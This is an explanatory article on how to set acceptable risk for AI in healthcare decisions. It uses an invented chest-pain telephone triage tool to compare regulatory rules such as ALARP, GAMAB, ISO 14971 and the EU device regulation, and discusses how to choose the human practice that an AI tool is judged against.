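# Setting acceptable risk for AI in high-stakes healthcare decisions

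## Risk, harm and the rules for accepting risk

Setting acceptable risk for artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare means deciding how much error, bias and opacity to accept when software makes or shapes a medical decision. Bias means that errors, benefits or harms differ systematically between patient groups in ways their medical needs do not justify. Opacity means that users or patients cannot find out why a decision-maker reached a particular output. Doctors and nurses also make mistakes, serve some groups worse than others and cannot always explain their judgements, so what counts as acceptable depends largely on how the software compares with the care it would replace. Nuclear and railway regulators have used explicit rules for accepting risk for decades, and medical-device law has its own rules.

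Telephone triage of chest pain, in which a nurse sorts callers by urgency, is a good working example. Most people who call a health line about chest pain have a problem such as a strained muscle or indigestion, but a few are having a heart attack and need an ambulance immediately. The nurse cannot examine callers and has to choose between sending an ambulance, arranging an appointment and advising them to stay at home. The interview study *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care* reports that nurses usually do this first sorting in Swedish primary care. They read the forms and messages that patients have filled in, then call or text back, and AI has so far played only a small part.

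Software can inform, recommend or act during a telephone triage call about a possible heart attack. If it informs, the nurse sees an estimated probability of a heart attack beside the caller's answers and decides for herself. If it recommends, it displays "send an ambulance" for her to confirm or override. If it acts, it questions the caller itself and then either dispatches the ambulance or ends the call with advice to rest. The harm from a wrong output depends on which role the software has. A nurse who hears breathlessness in a caller's voice may overrule a low estimate, but when the software acts alone, nobody else is on the line to hear it. Any statement of a system's intended purpose, meaning the task, users, patients and setting it is for, therefore has to cover what the system may do without human involvement.

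### Harm, hazard, risk and risk tolerance

Harm is injury or loss to a patient or to someone else, including a missed benefit that ordinary care would have given. Missed benefit matters a great deal in telephone triage, because a triage tool hardly ever injures anyone directly. For example, a blocked artery injures the patient, and the tool contributes to the harm if its error means that no ambulance comes. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international standard usually called ISO 14971, defines harm slightly differently, as damage to people's health, property or the environment.

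A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a false all-clear from a triage tool. ISO 14971 adds a step between hazard and harm, the "hazardous situation", in which someone is exposed to the hazard. For chest pain, the chain runs from a false all-clear (the hazard), through a caller who stays at home with a heart attack (the hazardous situation), to death or lasting heart damage (the harm). Each link has its own probability, since not every caller follows a false all-clear and not every heart attack at home is fatal. A service can therefore reduce harm without improving the software, for instance by ringing callers back after an hour.

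ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in nearly the same way. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines risk as the likelihood of the harm alone. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. A hospital board using that definition might record a missed savings target alongside an undiagnosed heart attack in the same risk register. Where lives are at stake, Ziosi and colleagues prefer the narrower safety definition, based on the probability and severity of harm, and it is the useful one here.

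Risk tolerance is the amount and kind of risk that a decision-maker will accept for expected benefits. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) refers to an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk" to achieve its objectives. In triage, the risks an organisation accepts fall mainly on patients, such as a person having a heart attack.

### Two kinds of error

A triage tool can miss an ill caller or alarm a well one, and a single accuracy figure hides which it does. Two measures keep the errors apart. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test or decision-maker correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. Take an imaginary tool and try it on 100 callers who are having a heart attack and 100 who are not:

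| Tool's output | 100 ill callers | 100 well callers |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 88 | 30 |
| Not an emergency | 12 | 70 |

An alert tool with 88% sensitivity and 70% specificity misses 12 of every 100 patients who have the condition and raises false alarms for 30 of every 100 who don't. Most tools of this kind compute a score and raise the alarm above some threshold, so their operators can trade one error for the other. Lowering the threshold might cut the misses to 4 and raise the false alarms to 50, with no change to the underlying model.

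Real callers are not split equally between people who are having a heart attack and people who are not. If 5 in every 100 people who ring about chest pain are having one, then among 100,000 callers the tool finds 4,400 of the 5,000 heart attacks and misses 600. It also sends 28,500 people who are not having a heart attack to hospital. Only about 13% of those it sends are having a heart attack, and among the 67,100 it clears, roughly 1 in 110 is. The number of people the tool harms therefore depends on how common heart attacks are among callers, as well as on its sensitivity and specificity.

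Published scores also need careful interpretation. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker, a program that questions patients and advises on urgency. The test cases came from real patients whom health services had triaged wrongly and whose cases had reached the regulators. The program scored 91% for accuracy and 94% for safety, which is encouraging given how the cases were chosen. But safety scores in this field generally do not count over-cautious advice as an error, so a program that sent everybody to hospital would score very well. The scores also cannot be compared with a nurse's record on ordinary calls, because the test used only cases that people had got wrong.

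### Four rules for calling a risk acceptable

The simplest rule is a fixed ceiling, a level of risk above which the activity may not go on. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The approach goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Its inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). For comparison, it listed the annual risk of death as about 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups of workers in industries such as mining, 1 in a million from a gas fire or explosion at home, and 1 in 10 million from lightning.

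HSE called the region between the two boundaries "tolerable", which it distinguished from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further when they can, whereas accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is".

The ceiling is less strict than it appears. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that most of ONR's numerical targets are policy for inspectors, and that only certain radiation dose limits have the force of law. ONR may let a plant run above the ceiling if nobody can do anything practicable about the risk in the short term and the operator has a plan to reduce it. Some stores of nuclear material are in this position, because the material remains even if the store is shut down. A chest-pain line is in much the same position, because people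 would still have heart attacks if it closed.

A more basic difficulty is that the ceiling is meant to protect bystanders. HSE observed that people want the risks others impose on them to be far smaller than the ones they choose. Someone living near a reactor gets little benefit from it and was already healthy, whereas a caller with chest pain is seeking help and is already in danger. Even without chest pain, a 60-year-old man had about a 1 in 65 chance of dying within the year from all causes, according to figures HSE published in 1992. That is some 150 times the nuclear ceiling. A ceiling makes more sense for harm that software causes to people who would otherwise have been fine, and for failures that affect many people at once. ONR has a separate target for accidents that could kill 100 or more. A nurse's mistake usually affects one caller, but a faulty update to a national triage tool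 could misdirect every caller that day.

**Reduction as far as reasonably practicable.** British safety law requires more than keeping a risk below a ceiling. The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 obliges those who create a risk to reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers usually speak of a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test compares the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The operator may stop reducing the risk only when that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to it. Because the test is deliberately weighted towards safety, it may well require a safeguard that costs twice what it saves, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject.

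The courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to include when judging gross disproportion, and ONR has no formula for it. ONR starts from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, which suggested a factor of 10 for high risks. In practice, inspectors usually begin with "relevant good practice", the standards that the regulator already recognises as satisfying the law, rather than with a calculation. They check whether the operator follows these standards, then ask whether it could reasonably do more. The duty applies at every level of risk, though ONR will not normally press for improvements where the risk is broadly acceptable.

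Relying on good practice is harder for medical AI because that practice must already exist. ONR's standards draw on decades of experience running reactors. Much of the practice for software that talks to patients is new, so the more demanding form of the test, with explicit calculations for each further safeguard, is needed more often.

French railways have long used a principle called GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). It requires that a new train-control system carry no more total risk than a comparable system already in service. The new system may be worse in one respect if it makes up for that elsewhere. Applying the principle only requires measuring the old and new systems, so no one has to say what a life is worth or set a tolerable number of deaths.

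This is probably the most intuitive of the rules for AI in healthcare. It depends on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the AI system and the risk under the practice it would replace, so any faults in that practice carry over into the standard. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often judge an AI system against human or automated systems that nobody ever formally certified. The argument that the AI is "no worse than baseline" then rests on an inference from limited data about both. A railway can look up the accident record of the line it is replacing, but few telephone services know how many heart attacks their nurses miss, because a caller who stays at home and dies may never be traced back to the call. The rule also considers only overall risk, so it could accept a tool that saves more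 lives in total while missing more heart attacks in women.

**Benefits that outweigh the risks.** European Union law on medical devices applies a fourth rule. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 permits a device to carry risks if they are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient and compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety, given the generally acknowledged state of the art. Manufacturers must also reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Because that clause does not mention cost, it is stricter on paper than ALARP.

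This test already applies to AI. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* (Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert, 2022) cites a count of 240 AI-based devices approved in Europe between 2015 and 2020. All were approved under device law, since the EU had no AI statute at the time. The later AI Act adds duties, including one on accuracy, but does not replace the test.

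Medicine already weighs risk against benefit. Chemotherapy would exceed any risk limit set for bystanders, but oncologists give it because the untreated cancer is worse. The regulation provides no common unit for comparing harms with benefits, so somebody has to decide how many unnecessary hospital trips are acceptable for each heart attack caught in time. ISO 14971 recognises benefits to a person's health, to the management of patients and to public health. Savings on nurses' wages do not count by themselves, but shorter waits funded by those savings might.

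### One system, different verdicts

Suppose a health service wants to let the imaginary tool from the table above act alone on chest-pain calls. The nurses who now take these calls have a sensitivity of 80% and the same specificity as the tool, 70%. Suppose also 2 in every 100 missed heart attacks end in a death that prompt care would have prevented. All these figures are invented.

| Per 100,000 calls | Nurses | AI tool |
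|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Heart attacks missed | 1,000 | 600 |
| Preventable deaths | 20 | 12 |
| Risk of such a death per call | 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 8,300 |
| Well callers sent to hospital | 28,500 | 28,500 |

GAMAB would allow the service because 12 deaths are fewer than 20 and nothing else has got worse. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would rule it out, at least for someone who calls once a year, but would also rule out the nurses, by a wider margin. Applying the ceiling only to the new service would therefore keep the more dangerous arrangement in place.

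ALARP depends on what else the service could do to reduce the risk. Suppose nurses could ring back the cleared callers for whom the tool's output was least certain, and that this would prevent 4 of the 12 deaths and cost £30 million a year. If the service values each prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £8 million, and the call-backs would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. With a disproportion factor of 10, the service would have to spend up to £80 million to prevent those deaths, so the tool is acceptable only with the call-backs. They would also bring the risk down to 1 in 12,500, which is under the ceiling.

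It is harder to say whether the tool would pass the European test. On these numbers it directs 4,400 people with heart attacks to hospital, more than the nurses do, and a manufacturer could reasonably argue that the benefits outweigh 12 deaths and a great many false alarms. The tool could still fail because the test also refers to the state of the art. If a rival product finds 95 heart attacks in 100 with no more false alarms, a tool that finds 88 becomes difficult to defend, even though the tool itself has not changed. The manufacturer would also have to explain why it had not built in the call-backs.

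GAMAB and the European benefit-risk test can lead to different decisions if the tool is slightly worse than the nurses. If its sensitivity were 78%, preventable deaths would rise to 22 and GAMAB would forbid it. Under the benefit-risk test, a manufacturer might still argue that giving everybody an immediate answer, instead of a long wait for a nurse, outweighs the added risk. People who agree on every figure in the table can disagree about whether shorter waits could ever justify two extra deaths, because that is a moral question. Partly for this reason, real regimes mix the rules. British nuclear regulation combines a ceiling on risk with ALARP, and EU device law combines a benefit-risk test with a duty to reduce risk.

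### How ISO 14971 and the NIST framework leave the level open

Two documents guide much of the practical work on these risks, and neither gives a number for the acceptable level. ISO 14971 is for manufacturers of medical devices, including software. It requires the manufacturer to write "criteria for risk acceptability", its counterpart to a risk tolerance, into a risk management plan. The manufacturer then identifies hazards and hazardous situations from the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the results with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer adds controls and checks whether they have created new risks. If the risk still exceeds the criteria and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may try to show that the benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer then judges all the remaining risks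 together, using criteria that can differ from those for single risks, and collects information once the device is in use.

ISO 14971 requires the criteria for accepting risk to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two makers of triage software could therefore both follow the standard while one tolerates a missed heart attack in every 200 calls and the other tolerates one in every 2,000. Regulators and the state of the art narrow the range, but the standard itself does not. Its stated reason is that those affected can each value a risk differently against the expected benefits. Perception also matters, and the standard lists exposures that people may regard differently, including those that seem involuntary, come from a poorly understood cause or fall on a vulnerable group. The risk from an opaque tool that answers frightened callers could meet all three descriptions.

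ISO 14971 explicitly excludes decisions on using a device in a particular clinical procedure. So a manufacturer's finding that the remaining risk is acceptable does not settle whether a service should use the tool on its chest-pain line at night with no nurse on duty.

The third edition, published in December 2019, is still current. ISO lists it as confirmed after periodic review, and the Serbian standards institute (ISS) dates the confirmation to 7 March 2025. The third edition gives more attention to benefits than the second and adds definitions of benefit, foreseeable misuse and the state of the art.

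The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is broader and looser, as it applies to AI in any sector and is voluntary. It explicitly uses the term "risk tolerance" but "does not prescribe" one. NIST advises organisations to follow any limits already set by law, their profession or their sector, and to define a reasonable tolerance of their own where none exist. It expects tolerances to differ between organisations and to change over time. The closest it comes to setting a limit is advising that development and deployment stop safely where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the risks can be managed. For medical uses, the most relevant passage may be a short one on the "human baseline". Managing the risk of a system that replaces human decisions requires some measure of how well humans make those decisions, and NIST acknowledges that this is hard to arrange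 systematically because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released on 26 January 2023, was still in force in early December 2026. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes a revision in progress, but no revised text had appeared by then. The White House ordered the revision in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST was to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST has also published companion documents, including a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026. The agency's AI topic page, now titled NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) and last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under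 its old name.

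## Choosing the existing practice to compare with

A comparator is the existing practice that an AI system must at least match, such as a triage nurse, a specialist or no care at all. People can apply the railway rule of "at least as good as the old system" only after deciding which practice counts as the old system, and healthcare usually has several candidates.

On a chest-pain phone line, the best clinician might be a cardiologist who takes the call, and the average clinician is a typical nurse. The best reasonably available clinician is the most accurate person who could actually have answered, perhaps the senior nurse on that shift. The comparison also depends on the clinician's tools. A nurse may normally work with a checklist and the caller's record, and may now see an AI estimate as well. Where there is no phone line, or nobody answers, the existing practice is that patients decide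 for themselves.

The imaginary tool from earlier finds 88 of every 100 heart attacks and, on its own, would leave 12 preventable deaths per 100,000 calls. The figures below are also invented, on the assumption that every practice it is compared with raises as many false alarms as the tool does.

| Who decides now | Sensitivity | Preventable deaths per 100,000 calls | Change if the tool takes over |
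|---|---|---|---|
| Callers, with no line to ring | 60% | 40 | 28 fewer |
| Average nurse without her checklist | 72% | 28 | 16 fewer |
| Average nurse with her checklist | 80% | 20 | 8 fewer |
| Senior nurse on the shift | 86% | 14 | 2 fewer |
| Average nurse who sees the tool's estimate | 92% | 8 | 4 more |
| Cardiologist | 95% | 5 | 7 more |

The tool saves lives if it replaces nurses who work without AI, but more patients die if it replaces cardiologists or nurses who already see its estimates. Cardiologists are probably too demanding a comparison, because handling 100,000 calls at ten minutes each would occupy about ten of them full time and take them away from their own patients.

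The comparison with a nurse who sees the tool's estimate is harder to dismiss, because a service that can buy the tool to act alone can usually buy it to advise. Comparing the tool with last year's nurses shows whether letting it act alone would be an improvement, but not whether a better arrangement was available with the same software.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, compare an AI system with the "best, reasonably available human" who could have made the decision instead. They specify "reasonably available" because even an outstanding clinician needs time off and cannot make every decision. The word "best" is there because some available clinicians are not very accurate, and outperforming a poor one is a weak reason to replace people. They add that, in practice, the comparator will often be whoever the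 system replaced. This makes the standard looser than it sounds, since that person is often only average. A tool with 83% sensitivity would pass if compared with the average nurse in the table but fail if compared with the senior nurse.

The fair comparator is often a mixture of what happens to callers who get through and to those who don't. If one caller in five gives up waiting and decides alone, and the existing service catches 80% of heart attacks among the callers it answers while those deciding alone catch 60%, the overall figure is 76%. The mixture may well differ between day and night, so a service could reasonably let the tool act alone only at night.

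No care is the easiest comparator for an AI tool to beat, and it is the right one only for patients who would otherwise get no care. A health service can also create that situation itself, for example by closing its nurse line to save money. Almost any tool would then pass a comparison with no care.

### Clinicians who already use AI

In the United States, a clinician working without AI is becoming a less realistic comparison. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions, whose monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The study covered 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who sent 270 million queries over that period. About 52% of the queries were about clinical decisions, particularly treatment,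 and about 14% were about diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about topics outside their specialty.

The study measured use, not the effect on patients, so it does not show whether these clinicians have become more accurate, or by how much. Its findings still affect how to read older trials, because a trial that showed in 2023 that a model beat unaided doctors may not be good evidence about the doctors the model would replace today. The accuracy of a clinician with AI also has to be measured directly. It cannot be calculated from her accuracy and the model's, because she may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

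### What the physicians in the MAI-DxO study could use

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) shows how much the choice of comparator can change a result. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case opens with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with the full case file provides only the findings requested. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and marks it correct if any remaining error would leave treatment largely unchanged.

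MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one who looks for evidence against the top disease on that list, and one who objects to wasteful tests. In the 2025 version of the study, its most accurate setting diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly. A cheaper setting diagnosed about 80% correctly, and its tests and visits cost an estimated $2,397 per case.

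The comparison group was 21 doctors from the US and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They averaged 19.9% accuracy on the 56 most recent cases, at $2,963 per case, and the best reached 41%. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online medical source, which was sensible because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But a doctor facing a baffling case would normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist.

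The version that *Science* published on 22 October 2026 also tested physicians with references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83% on the difficult cases, while physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. Giving doctors their ordinary tools therefore cut the gap from 61 percentage points to 47, but the system was still more than twice as accurate as a generalist working alone. The gap was smaller on a set of more typical emergency department cases, where the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

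The study did not include specialist teams, who would normally take over cases this hard. Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams of generalists and specialists. Each published case also comes with an established diagnosis, because a journal has little reason to publish a case that nobody solved. It would therefore be unfair to the system to treat 83% as a shortfall against the care that those patients eventually received.

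The right comparator depends on what a hospital or clinic wants the system for. The 36% figure is close to the right one for a remote clinic whose only doctor has a reference library and no specialist to call, and the system passes that comparison easily. The study provides no comparator for a teaching hospital that wants to stop referring patients to its specialists. None of the 304 difficult cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues also could not estimate how often the system diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

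### AI support in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study that Penda Health carried out with OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult at Penda's primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool ran in the background of the electronic record during a visit and warned the clinician when it detected a possible mistake, but the clinician still made every decision.

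The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ clearly between the groups. Because the reviewers worked from written records, some of the improvement could reflect fuller notes.

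The study compared care using AI Consult with the care that the same clinics would otherwise have given, which makes the result directly useful to Penda. It is much less useful to someone who wants to remove the clinician, because the study never measured AI Consult acting alone. A tool that catches many of a clinician's mistakes may also make many of its own that the clinician ignores. The percentages are also specific to these clinics. A clinic with fewer errors to begin with would probably have fewer for the tool to prevent, and the benefit might not justify the extra interruptions.

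### Why existing care is hard to measure

A comparator is useful only if someone knows how well it performs, and telephone services often lose track of the callers they wrongly clear. In the chest-pain example, the average nurses find 4,000 heart attacks and miss 1,000. If the service later hears about only 300 of the missed ones, its records will show a sensitivity of 93% (4,000 of 4,300), when the true figure is 80% (4,000 of 5,000). A trial that followed up every caller would measure the AI tool's sensitivity at 88%, and the service might reject the tool even though it finds more heart attacks than the nurses do.

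Laboratory tests can err the other way. A nurse who reads typed case summaries, without her checklist or the caller's voice, may do worse than she does at work. The physicians in the 2025 MAI-DxO study typed their questions into a chat window and spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case. This is a fair way to give people and software the same task, but it leaves out much of what doctors ordinarily do.

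Measuring the accuracy of existing practice precisely also takes many cases. Suppose a service follows up 2,000 callers and finds that 100 of them had heart attacks. If the nurses caught 80, their true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 72% and 88%. To narrow that range to two percentage points either side, the service would need around 1,500 heart attacks, which means following up about 31,000 callers. Few services will do this for a practice they already consider normal. Accuracy also varies between clinicians, as Mainz and colleagues point out, and in the same clinician over time, so a figure from one team may not apply to another.

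Sometimes there is no independent answer to check against, and a panel of doctors decides what the correct diagnosis was. Any mistake the panel shares with its colleagues then counts as correct, and a model that avoids the mistake scores worse.

A service that doesn't know its own error rate has a few reasonable options. It can run the tool silently beside the nurses for some months and follow up everyone, including people whom both would clear. It can assign callers at random to nurse or tool if the risk seems low enough. Or it can require the tool to do at least as well as the highest plausible estimate of the nurses' performance. The last option is cautious about the new system but may delay the replacement of a worse one.

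### The argument for a lower standard

The debate about double standards in medical AI has mostly been about whether software must explain its decisions better than doctors do. Mainz and colleagues extend it to accuracy. They argue that it can sometimes be permissible, perhaps even obligatory, to rely on an AI system that is less accurate than the available clinician. Their reasons are cost and speed, and they deliberately consider the hard case in which the system decides alone about deadly diseases.

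The argument from cost can be set out in four premises:

1. Healthcare resources are scarce, so money spent on one service is not available for another.
2. Some AI systems can do a clinician's task much more cheaply and only slightly less accurately.
3. The health service can use the savings to produce more health elsewhere than the lost accuracy costs.
4. Producing more health overall is a weighty moral reason, although other reasons can outweigh it.

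So there is sometimes a reason to use the less accurate system, though Mainz and colleagues do not claim that this reason is always decisive. They accept that a system no better than a coin toss would be pointless at any price, and their argument is compatible with a minimum accuracy that every patient is owed.

The first premise is hard to dispute. To support the second, they cite a review of AI in bone, joint and muscle imaging. The AI did better than clinicians in 38% of the studies, about the same in 58% and worse in 3.8%. Where it did worse, the average difference was about 5%. They also cite an estimate that AI could save Singapore roughly $15 million a year on diabetic screening by 2050. That estimate involves no loss of accuracy, so it shows that AI can save money, but not that the savings would justify a loss of accuracy.

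The third premise is true only if someone spends the savings on health. If the manufacturer raises its price until the savings disappear, or the finance ministry takes them, patients get a less accurate service and nothing in return. A hospital that relies on this argument should therefore be able to say what the money will buy.

The fourth premise is the most contested, and Mainz and colleagues test it themselves. They imagine a system that is slightly worse than clinicians at diagnosing gastric cancer but much cheaper. The health service spends the savings on better treatment for broken ankles, which are far more common.

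Suppose the system misses five more cancers a year, each costing a patient ten years of life, while 20,000 people with broken ankles each gain the equivalent of two healthy days. The cancer patients lose 50 years in total and the ankle patients gain about 110, so someone who simply adds up health should approve of the system. Many philosophers would not, because no ankle patient gains anything comparable to what each cancer patient loses. On their view, called partially aggregative, a large number of small benefits cannot outweigh a grave harm to one person, so they would save one life rather than spare a billion people a mild headache.

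One reply is that people do not know in advance which patient they will be. Almost anyone could break an ankle or develop gastric cancer, and a tiny increase in one risk might be worth accepting for better treatment of the other. This argument works reasonably well for the average member of the public, but badly for someone with a strong family history of gastric cancer, who can see beforehand that she will bear more of the added risk.

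Mainz and colleagues do not take sides on whether such trades are wrong. They say that even if they are, their argument still holds when a service accepts lower accuracy for a less serious disease in order to do more about a worse one. For example, a hospital could use a cheaper and slightly less accurate reader for ankle X-rays and move its radiologists to cancer scans. But they set out to discuss deadly diseases, and this narrower claim would cover chest pain only if the savings went to something about as serious as heart attacks. The version of the triage tool with 78% sensitivity causes two more deaths than the nurses. Most people who accept the premises could accept the tool if the money it saved paid for ambulance crews who prevented five deaths, but not if it paid for renovating the waiting room.

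The other argument, based on speed, applies only if delay is very harmful and unnecessary treatment is acceptable compared with late treatment or none. Mainz and colleagues use the example of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that kills roughly 30% of patients worldwide. Each hour of delay in treatment raises the risk of death by about 8%. A system called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before it becomes clinically apparent. Mainz and colleagues consider the main treatments, antibiotics and intravenous fluids, very safe for the individual patient, though overuse of antibiotics breeds resistance.

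In their example, 100 hospital patients develop sepsis. Clinicians detect 90 cases, but 15 patients die, 10 of them because the diagnosis came too late. The AI system detects only 80 cases, but early enough that all 80 patients survive. If half of the missed patients die either way, 10 patients die with the AI system, compared with 15 with the clinicians.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that early detection saves everyone. About 11% of the patients the clinicians detected died. If earlier treatment only halved that rate, the system would have about 14 deaths, and its advantage would almost vanish. The general point is still sound, and a chest-pain line that answers at once could have a similar advantage over one with a 40-minute queue.

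It is less clear that this amounts to a lower standard. The sepsis system saves more lives, so it passes an "at least as good" test that counts deaths. It fails only if the test counts correct predictions, which is a poor measure of safety. On the chest-pain line, where 5% of callers are having a heart attack, a program that told everybody to stay at home would be right 95% of the time while missing every heart attack. The average nurse would be right about 70% of the time. The argument from speed is best read as a reason to compare harms rather than accuracy scores. Only the argument from cost would require some patients to accept worse care.

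### The case for a higher standard

There are, however, several reasons to ask more of AI than of clinicians. One is that a faulty update can affect every call the tool handles. Suppose the chest-pain line takes 100,000 calls a year and a bad update halves the tool's sensitivity for a month. About 180 more people with heart attacks get a false all-clear, and nearly four of them die. That is serious, but the tool normally saves eight lives a year compared with the average nurses, so it still causes fewer deaths than they would over the year. If nobody notices the fault for a whole year, the tool causes 56 deaths, compared with 20 for the nurses.

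The danger therefore depends largely on how quickly the service can detect a fault, which is a reason to demand close monitoring and a way to switch back to nurses. Higher average accuracy would not help much. One advantage of shared faults over human ones is that a manufacturer can correct every copy of the software at once, whereas retraining every nurse would take much longer.

Shared faults also make second opinions less useful. If two nurses each miss 20% of heart attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 4%. Sending an ambulance whenever either nurse is worried would catch the other 96%, but would also cause more false alarms. Real nurses miss some of the same cases, so the benefit is smaller. Asking the same model twice may add nothing, because it is likely to miss the same callers again.

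Accountability is also weaker when software makes the mistake. A nurse who ignores an obvious heart attack can lose her licence, and the family can ask her what happened. With software, the manufacturer, the health service and the doctor who nominally supervises the line can each blame the others. This matters morally, but it is a questionable reason to demand greater accuracy. Nurses' error rate already reflects any extra care they take because they could lose their licence. The family still has a claim to an answer and to compensation, but a clear rule on who pays would meet that claim better than a few extra points of sensitivity.

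Unfamiliar errors are a stronger reason. Hospitals have long experience with the mistakes that tired or distracted people make, and they use checklists, handovers and shift limits to prevent or catch them. A language model might misread an unusual phrase or present a made-up detail as fact, and staff who are not looking for such errors may miss them. A model and a clinician with the same miss rate can therefore cause different amounts of harm if staff correct more of the clinician's mistakes before they reach the patient. A trial that measures patient outcomes would capture this difference, but a test on written cases would not.

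So a fair comparison may require more evidence about an AI system than anyone has collected about nurses, along with safeguards that nurses don't need. Whether it should also require fewer deaths is a separate question. If it does, some patients will die while the service waits for a better tool, even though an existing one already outperforms its staff. The public may still want that extra margin, and whether its wishes should settle the matter depends partly on who has the right to decide.

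### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

Every comparison so far has concerned marginal risk. A rule based only on marginal risk does not limit total risk, which becomes a problem when each approved system serves as the comparator for the next.

No trial can prove that two services are exactly equal, so a purchaser has to allow some shortfall. Suppose it allows a loss of two percentage points of sensitivity at each replacement. The nurses find 80% of heart attacks. A cheaper tool that finds 78% replaces them, then a still cheaper one that finds 76% replaces that tool. After five such replacements, the line finds 70%. Missed heart attacks have risen from 1,000 to 1,500 per 100,000 calls and preventable deaths from 20 to 30, although every replacement passed its test. In general, if each step may add a risk of *m* to a starting risk of *r*, the total after *n* steps can reach *r* + *nm*.

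The purchaser can prevent this decline by comparing every new tool with the original nurses. That requires measuring the nurses' performance accurately before they leave, because it can't be measured afterwards. The standard will also become outdated as treatment and patients change. Alternatively, the purchaser can compare each tool with the best system so far, which also prevents the decline but may rule out a cheap tool that would have served people who now get nothing. A fixed ceiling on total risk would also work, provided the existing service could meet it.

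Risks can also build up across a patient's care. One AI system may sort the calls, another summarise the record, a third read the scan and a fourth suggest the drug. If each adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, that may look negligible compared with the risk of the practice it replaced. But a patient who passes through all four faces an added risk of about 1 in 250. This total would be missed if each system were approved separately, so somebody would have to assess the whole course of care.

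Growth in use is harder to judge. An instant, free service will attract more callers. If the number doubles to 200,000, the tool with 12 deaths per 100,000 calls will have 24 deaths, more than the nurses ever had. Whether that is bad depends on what the new callers would have done otherwise. The tool is probably saving many of them if they would have stayed at home without seeking help, but it is putting some of them in danger if they would have called an ambulance.

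The existing practice can also get worse. Nurses who no longer take chest-pain calls may lose the skill, and new ones may never acquire it. A few years later, the tool would compare more favourably with the nurses on duty than it did at the start, even if it had not improved. Rapid progress in AI can also raise the baseline, so a service that still relies on nurses alone may eventually have to justify that choice.

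## How much inaccuracy to accept

In the comparisons so far, the chest-pain tool and the nurses raised the same number of false alarms, so the safer choice was whichever missed fewer heart attacks. But a new tool often makes more of one kind of error and fewer of the other, and the health service then has to decide how many needless hospital trips are as bad as one missed emergency.

### Why one accuracy figure cannot set a tolerance

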